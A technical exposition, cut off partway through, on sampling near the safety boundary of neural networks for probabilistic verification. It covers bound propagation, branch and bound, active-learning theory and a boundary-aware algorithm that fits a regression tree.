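# Sampling near the safety boundary of a neural network, and what it gains in verification

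## The safety boundary and what one sample shows about it

Boundary-aware sampling is a technique for checking whether a neural network behaves safely. It evaluates the network mostly on inputs near the boundary between safe and unsafe behaviour, whereas uniform sampling spreads evaluations evenly over all the inputs under study. The name comes from *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which uses it for one step of an algorithm that computes guaranteed limits on how often a network behaves safely when noise disturbs its inputs. An evaluation deep inside a safe area mostly confirms what nearby evaluations already showed, so the effort should go where the answer is still in doubt. How much this gains depends on what a single evaluation can establish.

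### The boundary in output space and in input space

A trained network is a fixed function $f$ that turns a list of input numbers into a list of output numbers. It alternates affine layers, which multiply by a weight matrix and add a constant vector, with simple nonlinear functions, most often the rectified linear unit, $\mathrm{ReLU}(z) = \max(z, 0)$. ACAS Xu, a family of 45 small networks for aircraft collision avoidance, is a standard test case for neural network verification. Each network takes five inputs describing an encounter with another aircraft and outputs five scores, one for each possible manoeuvre.

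Checking such a network requires an input region, usually a box (one interval for each input variable), and a safety property, which is a condition that the output must meet. Li and colleagues write the property as a set of linear inequalities, $C f(x) \ge a$. For example, it could require the score for turning left to be at least the score for turning right. The margin $g(x)$ is the smallest component of $C f(x) - a$. An input is safe when its margin is zero or more and unsafe otherwise.

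ReLUs can compute the minimum of two numbers, since $\min(p, q) = p - \mathrm{ReLU}(p - q)$, so the margin is the original network with some extra nodes and a single output. Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023) use the same trick in *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees*. To check that output $y_1$ stays below output $y_2$, they add one node that computes $y_2 - y_1$ and look at its sign.

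The safety boundary is the set of inputs where the margin is zero, and it separates safe inputs from unsafe ones. It is normally a thin surface. But a ReLU network's margin can be constant over a whole region, and if that constant is zero, the boundary has volume. In *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound*, Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2024) assume this case away and point out that raising the threshold from zero to some tiny positive number eliminates it.

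The safety boundary is simple in output space, where the inequalities $C y \ge a$ define a region with flat sides. The safe inputs are the preimage of that region, meaning all the inputs that the network maps into it. Finding the preimage requires working backwards through the network, which is hard because each ReLU can be either on (it passes its input through) or off (it outputs zero). Once the state of every ReLU is fixed, the network reduces to one affine map, and the boundary becomes a flat piece. But *Learning to Split* (2025) notes that a network with $N$ ReLUs has up to $2^N$ on-off patterns. For the 300 ReLUs of an ACAS Xu network, that is up to about $2 \times 10^{90}$ patterns. Many of them never occur for any input, but finding out which ones do takes a lot of computation.

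Li and colleagues call the boundary in input space "often not computable". This is slightly overstated for ReLU networks, where the computation is finite but infeasible at any interesting size. *Provable Preimage Under-Approximation for Neural Networks* (2023) reports that computing an exact preimage scales exponentially with the number of neurons, and instead builds an inner approximation from non-overlapping polytopes (flat-sided bodies). Networks with smooth activation functions such as tanh have no flat pieces to enumerate.

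The reachable set of an input region is the set of outputs the network can produce from it. The region is safe exactly when its reachable set lies inside the set of safe outputs. Computing the reachable set exactly is infeasible for all but small networks, so verifiers compute a larger set that is guaranteed to contain it.

### A running example

A network with two inputs and two ReLUs is small enough to do by hand. Let both inputs range over the unit square, $0 \le x_1, x_2 \le 1$, and let the margin be

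$$g(x) = 0.73 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1) - 0.5\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - 0.4).$$

On the square, the first ReLU is always on, so it returns $x_1$. The second switches on at $x_2 = 0.4$. Below that height, the margin is $0.73 - x_1$, and the boundary is the vertical segment $x_1 = 0.73$. Above it, setting the margin to zero gives $x_1 = 0.93 - 0.5\,x_2$, a sloping segment that starts at $(0.73, 0.4)$ and leaves the square at $(0.43, 1)$. Everything to the right of the two segments is unsafe. The unsafe area is a rectangle of $0.27 \times 0.4 = 0.108$ plus a trapezium above it of $0.6 \times (0.27 + 0.57)/2 = 0.252$, or 0.36 in total. The safe share of the square is therefore 0.64.

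Verification can mean answering at least three different questions about a picture like this. The oldest is whether the whole region is safe. Here the answer is no, and a single unsafe input proves it. Marzari and colleagues imagine two networks that both fail, one in a small patch around a single counterexample and the other in wide areas all over the input region. A verifier that returns only yes or no gives the same result for both. A second question is therefore which parts of the region are safe, for instance in order to retrain the network on the parts that aren't. A third is how probable unsafe behaviour is when the inputs follow a given distribution.

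If the inputs in the example are uniform, this probability equals the unsafe area, 0.36. Suppose instead that $x_1$ has density $2(1 - x_1)$, so that small values are more common, with $x_2$ still uniform. The probability of unsafe behaviour then drops to about 0.14, although the boundary hasn't moved.

The yes/no question is NP-complete for ReLU networks. Measuring the safe share is #P-hard, the counterpart of NP-hard for counting problems. Computing a complete map of the safe regions is at least as hard, because the map also gives the share. These are worst-case results, and Boetius and colleagues note that they leave open which particular problems a program can solve in practice.

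### What one evaluation settles

Evaluating the network at $(0.5, 0.5)$ gives a margin of $0.73 - 0.5 - 0.05 = 0.18$, so that input is safe. At $(0.9, 0.2)$ the margin is $-0.17$, so that input is unsafe. Each result is certain but applies to only one of infinitely many inputs.

Together the two evaluations do establish something about the boundary. The margin is continuous, so it must pass through zero somewhere on the straight line between the two inputs, and further evaluations along that line can pin the crossing down as closely as anyone likes. (It is at $x_1 = 0.73$, $x_2 = 0.3275$.)

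If we know how fast the margin can change, its size also gives a minimum distance to any unsafe input. In the example, the margin's slope never exceeds $\sqrt{1 + 0.5^2} \approx 1.12$, so a margin of 0.18 rules out any unsafe input within a distance of $0.18 / 1.12 \approx 0.16$. A guaranteed limit on the slope is hard to obtain for a real network. *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018) reports that limits found by multiplying the sizes of the weight matrices take little compute but can be very loose. Without a guaranteed limit, the margin only suggests how far away the boundary is. Even when the margin is small, the boundary may still be far away if the network is nearly flat around the sample.

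Without some further assumption, no number of safe evaluations can prove that a region contains nothing unsafe, even if the samples are chosen cleverly. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) gives an example with a small image classifier and a handwritten eight. A gradient-guided search with 200 steps and 10 random restarts found no change to the image that altered its classification, but an exhaustive search over changes of the same size found one that made the network classify it as a two.

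### Bounds over a whole box

Bound propagation replaces the single input with a box and computes guaranteed lower and upper limits on the output over all of it. The simplest version uses intervals. Gowal and colleagues describe each box by its centre $\mu$ and its half-widths $r$. An affine layer with weights $W$ and constant $b$ turns these into

$$\mu' = W\mu + b, \qquad r' = |W|\,r,$$

where $|W|$ is the matrix of absolute values; each output gets the worst combination of the input ends. ReLU never decreases, so for the nonlinear step it is enough to apply it to the two ends of each interval. The whole pass costs about as much as two ordinary evaluations of the network.

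On the full unit square, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1)$ lies in [0, 1]. Since $x_2 - 0.4$ lies in [−0.4, 0.6], $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - 0.4)$ lies in [0, 0.6] and half of it lies in [0, 0.3]. Subtracting the largest values of these two terms from 0.73 gives −0.57 and subtracting the smallest gives 0.73, so the margin lies in [−0.57, 0.73].

A box is safe if the lower limit of its interval is zero or more, and unsafe throughout if the upper limit is below zero. Otherwise the bounds are inconclusive, as they are for the full square. A method is sound if, whenever it calls a region safe or unsafe, that is true of every point in the region. Interval bounds are sound because the true margin always lies within the computed interval.

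Cutting the square into three vertical strips gives a better result:

| Strip | Interval bounds on the margin | Verdict | Area |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ in [0, 0.4] | [0.03, 0.73] | safe | 0.4 |
| $x_1$ in [0.4, 0.8] | [−0.37, 0.33] | undecided | 0.4 |
| $x_1$ in [0.8, 1] | [−0.57, −0.07] | unsafe | 0.2 |

Three quick computations show that the safe share is at least 0.4 and at most $1 - 0.2 = 0.8$. The gap between these limits is 0.4, which is the share of inputs still undecided. The true value, 0.64, lies between the limits, but the table doesn't contain enough information to locate it.

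Interval bounds are exact in this example because each input enters the formula for the margin only once. In a real network, every input reaches the output along many paths, and interval arithmetic treats the paths as if they could vary independently. *Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2018) illustrates this with a toy steering network whose two hidden neurons compute $2x + 3y$ and $x + y$, and whose output is the first minus the second. With $x$ in [4, 6] and $y$ in [1, 5], intervals give an output between 0 and 22, which is too wide to prove that the steering angle stays within 20. But an output of 22 would need $x = 6$ in the first neuron and $x = 4$ in the second. Keeping the formulas in symbolic form lets the difference simplify to $x + 2y$, which gives the true range, 6 to 16. The looseness gets worse with depth, and *Scaling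 Mixed-Integer Programming for Certification of Neural Network Controllers Using Bounds Tightening* (2024) describes it as growing exponentially from layer to layer.

CROWN, introduced by Zhang and colleagues, tracks such dependencies. It encloses each nonlinear function between two straight lines. For a ReLU whose input $z$ ranges from $\ell < 0$ to $u > 0$, the upper line joins the two ends of the graph, and the lower line is $\alpha z$ for some slope $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. Starting at the output, CROWN substitutes these lines layer by layer until only the network's inputs remain. This gives two linear functions of $x$ that bound the margin from below and above everywhere in the box, and their extremes over the box are easy to compute. The method also handles tanh, sigmoid and arctan. In 2018 it could certify a network of over 10,000 neurons in about a minute on one processor core.

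CROWN is usually much tighter than intervals, but this is not guaranteed for every choice of lines. *Towards Evaluating and Training Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* (2021) attributes the cases where CROWN is looser to its default rule, which picks the slope $\alpha$ that minimizes the area between the two lines. The running example is one of these cases. For the second ReLU, the rule picks $\alpha = 1$, and the upper bound on the margin becomes $0.93 - x_1 - 0.5\,x_2$. This bound reaches 0.13 in the right-hand strip, so CROWN leaves the strip undecided, although plain intervals proved it unsafe. With $\alpha = 0$, the bound is −0.07 again. Later versions of CROWN search for good slopes automatically.

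That strip comes within 0.07 of the boundary without touching it, so slightly loose bounds are enough to leave it undecided. A box that the boundary crosses contains both safe and unsafe inputs, so no sound method can put it in either class. Better bounds can shrink the undecided zone on either side of the boundary, but the boxes it crosses will remain undecided.

### Branch and bound

The usual way to handle an undecided box is branch and bound, which splits the box, bounds the parts, sets aside those that are now decided and repeats the process on the rest. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, Turkaslan and colleagues, 2019) showed that earlier verification methods were special cases of branch and bound, and most modern verifiers still follow this pattern. An input split cuts the box itself, while a neuron split fixes one ReLU as on or off (*Closing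 the Loop*, 2026). Boundary-aware sampling concerns input splits because its goal is to partition the input region into boxes.

Smaller boxes give tighter bounds, and Wang and colleagues prove that for networks with a limited slope, the overestimate shrinks to any desired precision after finitely many splits. For the yes/no question, the process can stop at the first unsafe input, so verifiers often search for one by gradient descent before they compute any bounds. There is no such shortcut for the probability. Boetius and colleagues get a lower limit by adding up the probabilities of the boxes proved safe, and an upper limit by subtracting the total probability of the boxes proved unsafe from one. The boundary may run through the whole region, and the algorithm has to surround all of it with small boxes before the two limits are within a chosen tolerance of each other. The algorithm of Li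 and colleagues computes the limits in the same way but creates the boxes differently.

The designer chooses which box to split and where to cut it. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on a leading verifier built on CROWN, gives two common rules. One halves the longest edge. The other halves the edge with the largest product of length and absolute slope in the linear lower bound, on the grounds that this input contributes most to the uncertainty. The two rules cut the example's undecided middle strip differently. The first cuts $x_2$, whose edge has length 1, against 0.4 for $x_1$. The second cuts $x_1$, because the lower bound is $0.73 - x_1 - 0.3\,x_2$, which gives $x_1$ a score of 0.4 and $x_2$ a score of 0.3.

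Neither cut settles anything, because the boundary runs through both halves either way. Making both cuts divides the strip into four equal quarters, which takes three cuts in total and settles one quarter, of area 0.1, as safe. Cutting across the strip at $x_2 = 0.4$, and then cutting the part below at $x_1 = 0.73$, takes only two cuts and settles a safe box of area $0.33 \times 0.4 = 0.132$. But 0.4 and 0.73 came from the formula for the boundary, which nobody has for a network of realistic size. A verifier has to choose where to evaluate or split next using only evaluations, each of which settles a point, and bounds, which settle a box if it lies clear of the boundary.

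## Mathematical results on how many evaluations are saved

Two branches of mathematics have theorems on how many evaluations choosing where to sample can save, though most of this work was not done with neural networks in mind. Numerical analysts call the task level-set approximation, or finding where an unknown function is zero from as few evaluations as possible. Learning theorists call it active learning. An active learner chooses which inputs to have labeled (here, as safe or unsafe), whereas a passive learner gets labels for randomly drawn inputs.

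### One input

Suppose a network has one input between 0 and 1, is safe at 0 and unsafe at 1, and switches only once in between. Evaluating the midpoint shows which half contains the switch, and the next evaluation is at the middle of that half. Ten evaluations narrow the switch to an interval of length $1/2^{10} = 1/1024$. On the bottom edge of the running example's square, where the margin is $0.73 - x_1$, the evaluations are at 0.5 (safe), 0.75 (unsafe), 0.625 (safe) and so on. After ten of them, the boundary is known to lie between 0.7294 and 0.7305. Evenly spaced points would require 1,023 evaluations for the same precision.

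To reach a precision of $\varepsilon$, halving takes about $\log_2(1/\varepsilon)$ evaluations and an even grid takes about $1/\varepsilon$. *Interactive Machine Learning* (2025) gives this as the standard example of an exponential gain from active learning. Randomly drawn inputs also need on the order of $1/\varepsilon$ evaluations.

Halving depends on the network switching between safe and unsafe only once. If the network is safe at both ends and unsafe on a short stretch in the middle, halving can't begin until an evaluation happens to land in that stretch, because the method needs one safe and one unsafe result to start from.

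### Counting the cells that the boundary crosses

With two inputs the boundary is a curve, and halving along one line finds only one point of it. A better measure of the work is the number of small boxes that the curve passes through. Divide the running example's square into a regular grid of boxes, or cells, of side $h$:

| Side $h$ | Cells in the grid | Cells the boundary crosses | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
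| 0.1 | 100 | 13 | 13% |
| 0.05 | 400 | 26 | 6.5% |
| 0.025 | 1,600 | 52 | 3.25% |

Halving the side of the cells quadruples their number but only doubles the number that the boundary crosses. Interval bounds are exact in this example, so a single bound computation decides any cell the boundary doesn't cross, and that cell never needs splitting. Starting from the grid of 100 cells and splitting only the crossed cells into four takes $100 + 4 \times 13 + 4 \times 26 = 256$ bound computations to reach the finest level. Bounding every cell of the fine grid takes 1,600 and leaves the same gap, 0.0325.

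In $d$ dimensions the grid has $h^{-d}$ cells. The boundary has one dimension fewer, so it normally crosses on the order of $h^{-(d-1)}$ of them, and the saving is a factor of order $1/h$ whatever the number of inputs. One input is a special case because the boundary is a single point, which lies in one cell at every level. The number of evaluations is then proportional to the number of levels, which is logarithmic in $1/h$. With two or more inputs, the finest level contains most of the crossed cells and so requires most of the evaluations.

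The saving does nothing about the exponential growth with $d$. At $h = 0.01$, a network with five inputs, like those of ACAS Xu, has $10^{10}$ cells, and the boundary crosses something like $10^8$. The picture is worse still for a fixed budget. With $n$ evaluations, a uniform grid reaches a side of about $n^{-1/d}$, and a grid confined to the boundary reaches about $n^{-1/(d-1)}$. Leaving out constant factors, a million evaluations give:

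| Inputs $d$ | Side of a uniform grid | Side of a grid along the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.001 | 0.000001 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| 5 | 0.063 | 0.032 |
| 20 | 0.50 | 0.48 |

Knowing exactly where to look makes the resolution twice as fine with five inputs, but makes almost no difference with twenty. The two exponents have also been proved, at least for functions that are constant on each side of a boundary. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) cites a 2005 result by Willett and co-authors that the best achievable error falls as $n^{-1/d}$ for passive sampling and as $n^{-1/(d-1)}$ for active sampling.

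### Finding those cells without knowing the boundary

The count so far requires knowing which cells the boundary crosses. In *An Adaptive Sampling Algorithm for Level-set Approximation*, Croci, Haji-Ali and Powell (2025) give an algorithm that finds these cells as it runs, and they prove that it needs the same number of evaluations up to a constant factor. The algorithm approximates the set where a function $f$ of $d$ inputs is zero, which is the safety boundary when $f$ is the margin.

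The analysis requires $f$ to be Lipschitz continuous, meaning its slope never exceeds some number $K$. It also requires $f$ to move away from zero fast enough that, for small $a$, the inputs with $|f(x)| \le a$ fill a volume of at most $\rho_0\, a$, where $\rho_0$ is a constant.

These two conditions bound the number of cells that can contain a zero of $f$. Suppose $f$ is zero somewhere in a cell of side $h$. No two points of the cell are more than $\sqrt{d}\,h$ apart, so $|f| \le K\sqrt{d}\,h$ throughout the cell. The inputs that satisfy this inequality have a total volume of at most $\rho_0 K \sqrt{d}\,h$. Since each cell has volume $h^d$, at most $\rho_0 K \sqrt{d}\, h^{-(d-1)}$ cells can contain a zero. In the running example, $K \approx 1.12$ and $\rho_0 = 2$, so the bound is about $3.2/h$ cells, compared with a true number of $1.3/h$.

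The algorithm begins with a uniform grid and refines it uniformly a few times. From then on it treats each cell separately. It evaluates $f$ at a fixed number of points in the cell, fits a simple function $\hat f$ to the results (a bilinear one in the experiments) and computes

$$\hat\delta = \frac{\min |\hat f|}{h^{r}},$$

where the minimum runs over the cell and $r$ is the order of the fit, meaning that the fitting error shrinks in proportion to $h^r$. The numerator measures how close the fitted function comes to zero, and the denominator how far off the fit may be. If $\hat\delta$ is below a threshold, the algorithm splits the cell; otherwise it leaves the cell alone for good.

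If the thresholds are too low, the algorithm abandons cells that the boundary crosses, and if they are too high, it splits cells far from the boundary and loses the saving. Croci and colleagues give an explicit formula that avoids both problems. With it, the algorithm in effect splits a cell only when $|\hat f|$ drops below some multiple of $h$. Their proof requires the order $r$ to be greater than 1 when errors are measured by their maximum.

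They measure the final error as the volume of inputs where $\hat f$ and $f$ have opposite signs, which for a margin is the volume that the fit misclassifies. With a smallest cell side $h$, the expected error is of order $h^r$, the same as if the algorithm had refined the whole region to that side. The cost of reaching an error of $\varepsilon$ is of order

$$\varepsilon^{-(d-1+r/\beta)/r} \quad\text{instead of}\quad \varepsilon^{-(d+r/\beta)/r}$$

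for uniform refinement. Here $\beta$ describes the noise: an evaluation that costs $M$ has an error of order $M^{-\beta}$. Averaging random trials gives $\beta = 1/2$, and for exact evaluations the term $r/\beta$ drops out. Either way the ratio of the two costs is $\varepsilon^{-1/r}$, which is the factor $1/h$ again. With $r = 2$ and $\varepsilon = 10^{-4}$ it is about 100, for two inputs as for five.

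Croci and colleagues tested the algorithm on two standard functions with complicated zero sets, one with two inputs and one with three, adding random noise to every evaluation. With noise, the theorem predicts that the computation required grows as $\varepsilon^{-2.5}$ and $\varepsilon^{-3}$, respectively, compared with $\varepsilon^{-3}$ and $\varepsilon^{-3.5}$ for uniform refinement. They report that their measurements match the predicted rates, but they show this in plots and give no fitted exponents.

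The third test is closer to a safety problem. A beam made of an uncertain elastic material bends under its own weight and an applied force, and the algorithm looks for the combinations of beam shape and force at which it bends too far with a probability of 5%. Each random trial requires solving a nonlinear differential equation, so evaluations take a lot of computation. The work grew with the refinement level as predicted, but the test could not check the error because the exact boundary is unknown. None of the three tests involves a neural network or more than three inputs.

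In *The Sample Complexity of Level Set Approximation*, Bachoc, Cesari and Gerchinovitz (2020) prove an earlier optimality result for exact evaluations. They introduce a family of algorithms called Bisect and Approximate, which also reduce the problem to fitting the function locally, and show that these algorithms have the best possible rate for Hölder functions, whose values change over a distance $t$ by at most a constant times some power of $t$.

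All of these theorems compare against a uniform grid, but branch and bound never splits a decided box, so the counting argument applies to it too. If the bounds on a box of side $h$ overshoot the true range of the margin by at most $Ch$, the box can stay undecided only if the margin comes within $Ch$ of zero somewhere in it. There are again on the order of $h^{-(d-1)}$ such boxes, with a larger constant, so an ordinary verifier already saves the factor of $1/h$. Better-placed samples and cuts can mainly reduce the constant, unless the boundary runs parallel to the sides of the boxes, like the lower piece in the running example. A smaller constant may still help a lot in practice, but these theorems don't show how much smaller it can get.

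### Line searches along a smooth boundary

In 2007, Castro and Nowak proposed a different strategy, which reduces the problem with many inputs to a series of one-dimensional searches. *An Adaptive Strategy for Active Learning with Smooth Decision Boundary* (Locatelli, Carpentier and Kpotufe, 2017) analyses and extends it. The setting assumes that the boundary is the graph of a function $b$. For an input $(\tilde x, x_d)$, where $\tilde x$ holds the first $d-1$ coordinates, the label changes at the height $x_d = b(\tilde x)$, so every line in the direction of $x_d$ crosses the boundary exactly once.

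The strategy divides the range of $\tilde x$ into cells, picks a line in each cell and uses bisection to find where the line crosses the boundary. Because the boundary is smooth, the crossing on one line is a good estimate of the crossings on nearby lines, so the learner extends it over the whole cell, either as a constant or by fitting a polynomial through several crossings.

In the running example, $x_1$ can serve as the height. Ten horizontal lines at $x_2 = 0.05, 0.15, \dots, 0.95$ each cross the boundary once. The boundary shifts sideways by at most 0.5 per unit of $x_2$, so extending a crossing by 0.05 up and down adds an error of at most 0.025. Searching each line much more finely than that gains little. Five halvings per line reduce the interval to about 0.03 and take 50 evaluations in total. A uniform grid with a spacing of 0.03 in $x_1$ on the same ten lines would take over 300.

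The error rates also cover noisy labels, where an evaluation at $x$ returns the label 1 with probability $\eta(x)$ and the boundary is where $\eta(x) = 1/2$. They depend on the following quantities:

- $n$ is the number of labels and $d$ the number of inputs.
- $s$ is the smoothness of the boundary. With $s = 1$ its slope is limited but it may have kinks; a larger $s$ means that it has that many well-behaved derivatives.
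- $\kappa \ge 1$ describes the noise near the boundary. At a distance $t$ from it (measured along $x_d$), $\eta$ differs from 1/2 by at least a constant times $t^{\kappa-1}$. With $\kappa = 1$ the probability jumps at the boundary, and a larger $\kappa$ means a flatter transition.
- $\kappa'$ describes how much the inputs near the boundary matter. Misclassifying everything within a distance $t$ adds at most a constant times $t^{\kappa'}$ to the error.

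The error in question is the excess error, which is how much more often the learner's classifier is wrong than the best possible classifier. Up to logarithmic factors, active learning achieves

$$n^{-\frac{s\kappa'}{2s(\kappa-1)+d-1}},$$

and Locatelli and colleagues prove that, for $\kappa > 1$ and $\kappa' > \kappa - 1$, no active method has a better rate and no passive method can beat

$$n^{-\frac{s\kappa'}{s(\kappa+\kappa'-1)+d-1}}.$$

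In Castro and Nowak's original setting with uniformly distributed inputs, $\kappa' = \kappa$ and the two denominators differ by $s$. As $\kappa$ approaches 1, the case without noise, the rates become $n^{-s/(d-1)}$ and $n^{-s/(s+d-1)}$. For a boundary with kinks ($s = 1$), these are $n^{-1/(d-1)}$ and $n^{-1/d}$, which match the exponents from the cell count.

Sampling near the boundary gains more when the boundary is smoother. With five inputs and a million labels, and ignoring constants, its error is about 0.03 when $s = 1$, compared with 0.06 for uniform sampling. When $s = 2$, the errors are about 0.001 and 0.01. However, the flat pieces of a ReLU network's boundary meet at folds, so only $s = 1$ is safe to assume over the whole region.

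The exponent $\kappa'$ depends on the distribution of the inputs. If no inputs fall within some fixed distance of the boundary, the active learner reaches zero excess error with high probability, because it only has to place its estimate of the boundary inside this empty zone. *Nonparametric active learning for cost-sensitive classification* (2023) likewise finds that the probability mass at the boundary determines the gain over passive learning in problems with several classes.

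Castro and Nowak's version needed to know $s$ and $\kappa$ in advance to choose the cell size. Locatelli and colleagues removed that requirement. Their method starts with coarse cells and repeats the searches on finer ones until the labels run out. It tries a series of guesses for $s$, keeping any label already assigned under a lower guess. Noise also complicates the halving, because a midpoint close to the boundary returns almost random labels. The line search therefore samples the midpoint and the two quarter points repeatedly. It halves the interval as soon as the labels show either which side of the boundary the midpoint is on or which sides the two quarter points are on.

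### When the gain disappears

Castro and Nowak assume that a safe interval has no unsafe stretch in its middle. Without some such assumption, choosing the inputs may save no evaluations. Hanneke and Yang (2014), in *Minimax Analysis of Active Learning*, trace this to the star number of the class of classifiers that could be the true one. The star number is the largest $m$ for which there are inputs $x_1, \dots, x_m$, a classifier $h_0$ and further classifiers $h_1, \dots, h_m$ in the class such that each $h_i$ disagrees with $h_0$ on $x_i$ but on none of the other listed inputs. If $h_0$ is the true classifier, only the label of $x_i$ can rule out $h_i$, so the learner has to ask for all $m$ labels.

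The star number is 2 for a single threshold on a line. It is infinite for intervals because, for any number of inputs, we can let $h_0$ classify every listed input as safe and let $h_i$ have a small unsafe interval around $x_i$ containing no other listed input. It is also infinite for straight boundaries in two or more dimensions, because a straight line can separate any one of a finite set of points on a circle from the others.

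Let $\mathfrak{s}$ be the star number and $V$ the VC dimension, which is the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible combination. For labels without noise, Hanneke and Yang prove that the number of labels needed for an error of $\varepsilon$ is, up to constants, at least the larger of $\min(\mathfrak{s}, 1/\varepsilon)$ and $V$, and at most

$$\min\left(\mathfrak{s},\ \frac{V}{\varepsilon},\ \frac{\mathfrak{s}V}{\log \mathfrak{s}}\right) \log\frac{1}{\varepsilon}.$$

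A finite star number therefore gives the exponential gain of halving. With an infinite one, the active learner needs on the order of $1/\varepsilon$ labels in the worst case, the same dependence on $\varepsilon$ as passive learning. (Under one standard model of noisy labels, active learning keeps some advantage for every class of finite VC dimension. That is no help here, because a network's outputs aren't noisy.)

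This is a worst case over all input distributions and all classifiers in the class. For straight boundaries, the worst distribution is concentrated entirely on a set like the circle, and a uniform distribution is easier to learn from. A 2010 theorem by Balcan, Hanneke and Vaughan seems to contradict this result. According to the summary in *Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings* (2025), the theorem shows that active learning always needs asymptotically fewer labels.

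Intervals show how both can be true. A learner needs on the order of $1/w$ evaluations to find an unsafe interval of width $w$, and can then locate its two ends by halving. For any fixed $w$, the savings from halving eventually outweigh the initial search. But no single budget works for every $w$, and a learner that has seen only safe labels can't tell whether there is an unsafe interval it hasn't found. A network can have undiscovered unsafe regions of this kind. If the learner knows that the interval is at least $w$ wide, the star number drops to between $\lfloor 2/w \rfloor$ and $\lfloor 2/w \rfloor + 2$, or about 200 for a width of 0.01.

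The algorithm of Croci and colleagues is not subject to this limit because it uses the size of the margin as well as its sign. Given a proven bound on the slope, a large margin at one input rules out unsafe pockets nearby, whereas a safe or unsafe label applies only to the input itself.

A margin close to zero over a wide area causes a different problem. Kpotufe, Yuan and Zhao (2022), in *Nuances in Margin Conditions Determine Gains in Active Learning*, study noisy labels whose probabilities vary smoothly over the inputs. With two labels, let $\Delta(x)$ be the difference between their probabilities at $x$. Theorists use two versions of what looks like the same condition, with a constant exponent $\gamma > 0$:

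$$P(|\Delta(x)| \le \tau) \lesssim \tau^{\gamma} \qquad\text{or}\qquad P(0 < |\Delta(x)| \le \tau) \lesssim \tau^{\gamma}.$$

Both conditions require near-ties to be rare, but the second also allows exact ties over a whole region, where either label is equally good. Passive learning has the same rate under both, $n^{-q(\gamma+1)/(2q+d)}$, where $q \le 1$ is the smoothness exponent of the probabilities. Under the first condition, an active learner improves this to $n^{-q(\gamma+1)/(2q+d-q\gamma)}$. Under the second, if the inputs are spread nearly uniformly and $q\gamma \le d$, Kpotufe and colleagues prove that no active learner has a better rate than passive learning. With $d = 2$ inputs and $q = \gamma = 1$, an active learner's error can fall as $n^{-2/3}$ under the first condition but only as $n^{-1/2}$ under the second.

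An active learner can't distinguish an exact tie from a very small difference, so it keeps using labels in a region where either classification is equally good. The lost advantage depends on the size of that region. If ties cover only a small share of the inputs, the error bound has a slow term multiplied by a power of that share, and active learning keeps an advantage until that term dominates. If the inputs are far from uniform, active learning also keeps an advantage over the worst case of passive learning, because random samples may miss parts of the boundary that an active learner can sample directly.

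### Which assumptions a trained network meets

A trained ReLU network meets the easier assumptions. Its evaluations are exact apart from rounding, so the noise terms in these rates vanish. The network is also Lipschitz continuous, because it is a finite chain of affine maps and ReLUs. The noise terms do apply when each sample is one run of a random simulation, where Gaussian-process methods are common.

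The theorem of Croci and colleagues requires a fit of order $r > 1$, and a function with kinks just misses this condition. Where a kink crosses a cell, the error of a bilinear fit shrinks only in proportion to $h$, so $r = 1$. The cell count doesn't depend on this condition, so it still holds. In verification, guaranteed bounds can also replace the fitted function in deciding which cells to split.

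A flat margin is a more serious obstacle. If the margin is exactly zero over a whole region, the volume of inputs with $|g(x)| \le a$ doesn't shrink to zero with $a$, and the estimate of the cell count no longer holds. A tiny shift of the threshold removes that case, but a margin that is almost zero over a wide area formally satisfies the condition and is nearly as bad in practice. Suppose the running example had a margin of 0.001 on a fifth of the square, and the algorithm split every cell where the fitted margin is below $h$. At $h = 0.01$ it would split about 2,000 cells on the plateau, compared with about 130 that the boundary crosses, and it would keep splitting the plateau until $h$ reached 0.001. Bound propagation may do better here, because if it can establish that no ReLU changes state within a box, CROWN's bounds are exact and a margin of 0.001 is enough to prove the whole box safe.

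The boundary may also be heavily folded, because a network with many ReLUs can bend it many times. Folding increases the boundary's area, and the constant in the cell count grows with that area. For example, a boundary that runs up and down the unit square 50 times at even spacing crosses all 100 cells at $h = 0.1$, so concentrating on the boundary saves nothing. The saving appears only once the cells are narrower than the gaps between folds. At $h = 0.001$, the boundary crosses about 50,000 of a million cells. A computer can handle a grid that fine with two inputs, but with five inputs the grid has $10^{15}$ cells, and a boundary that crosses 5% of them still leaves $5 \times 10^{13}$ to examine.

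## Choosing samples near the boundary and fitting a tree to them

In the running example, the formula for the margin showed where to cut the undecided strip. Li and colleagues instead use samples to estimate where to cut. Their algorithm evaluates the network at many inputs, keeps mainly those with a margin close to zero, and fits a regression tree to them. The tree's cuts divide the region into boxes, and bound propagation then shows which boxes are safe or unsafe. An April 2026 preprint gives the formulas, and the paper appeared at the Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence in August.

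### The algorithm step by step

The algorithm starts from a network, a safety property, a box of inputs, a probability distribution over that box and a tolerance $\varepsilon$. It then proceeds as follows:

1. Draw a batch of inputs from the box, some uniformly and the rest from the given distribution. Two weights set the mix.
2. Evaluate the network on the batch and check that both safe and unsafe inputs occur.
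3. Rank the inputs by how close they are to the safety boundary and discard them at random, with a probability that rises with the rank.
4. Repeat until there are enough samples or the number of attempts reaches a limit. Fill any shortfall with ordinary draws.
5. Fit a regression tree of limited depth to the samples. Each leaf of the tree is a box.
6. Run CROWN on each leaf and classify it as safe, unsafe or undecided.
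7. Pick the undecided box with the highest probability and repeat the process inside it.
8. Stop when the undecided boxes have a total probability below $\varepsilon$, and return a lower limit $L$ and an upper limit $U$ on the probability of safe behaviour.

Step 1 draws some samples from the input distribution, which puts them where a wrong or missing verdict would change the answer most. It draws others uniformly to cover regions that have low probability under that distribution. For instance, if $x_1$ has density $2(1 - x_1)$, only 1% of draws from the distribution have $x_1$ above 0.9, compared with 10% of uniform draws.

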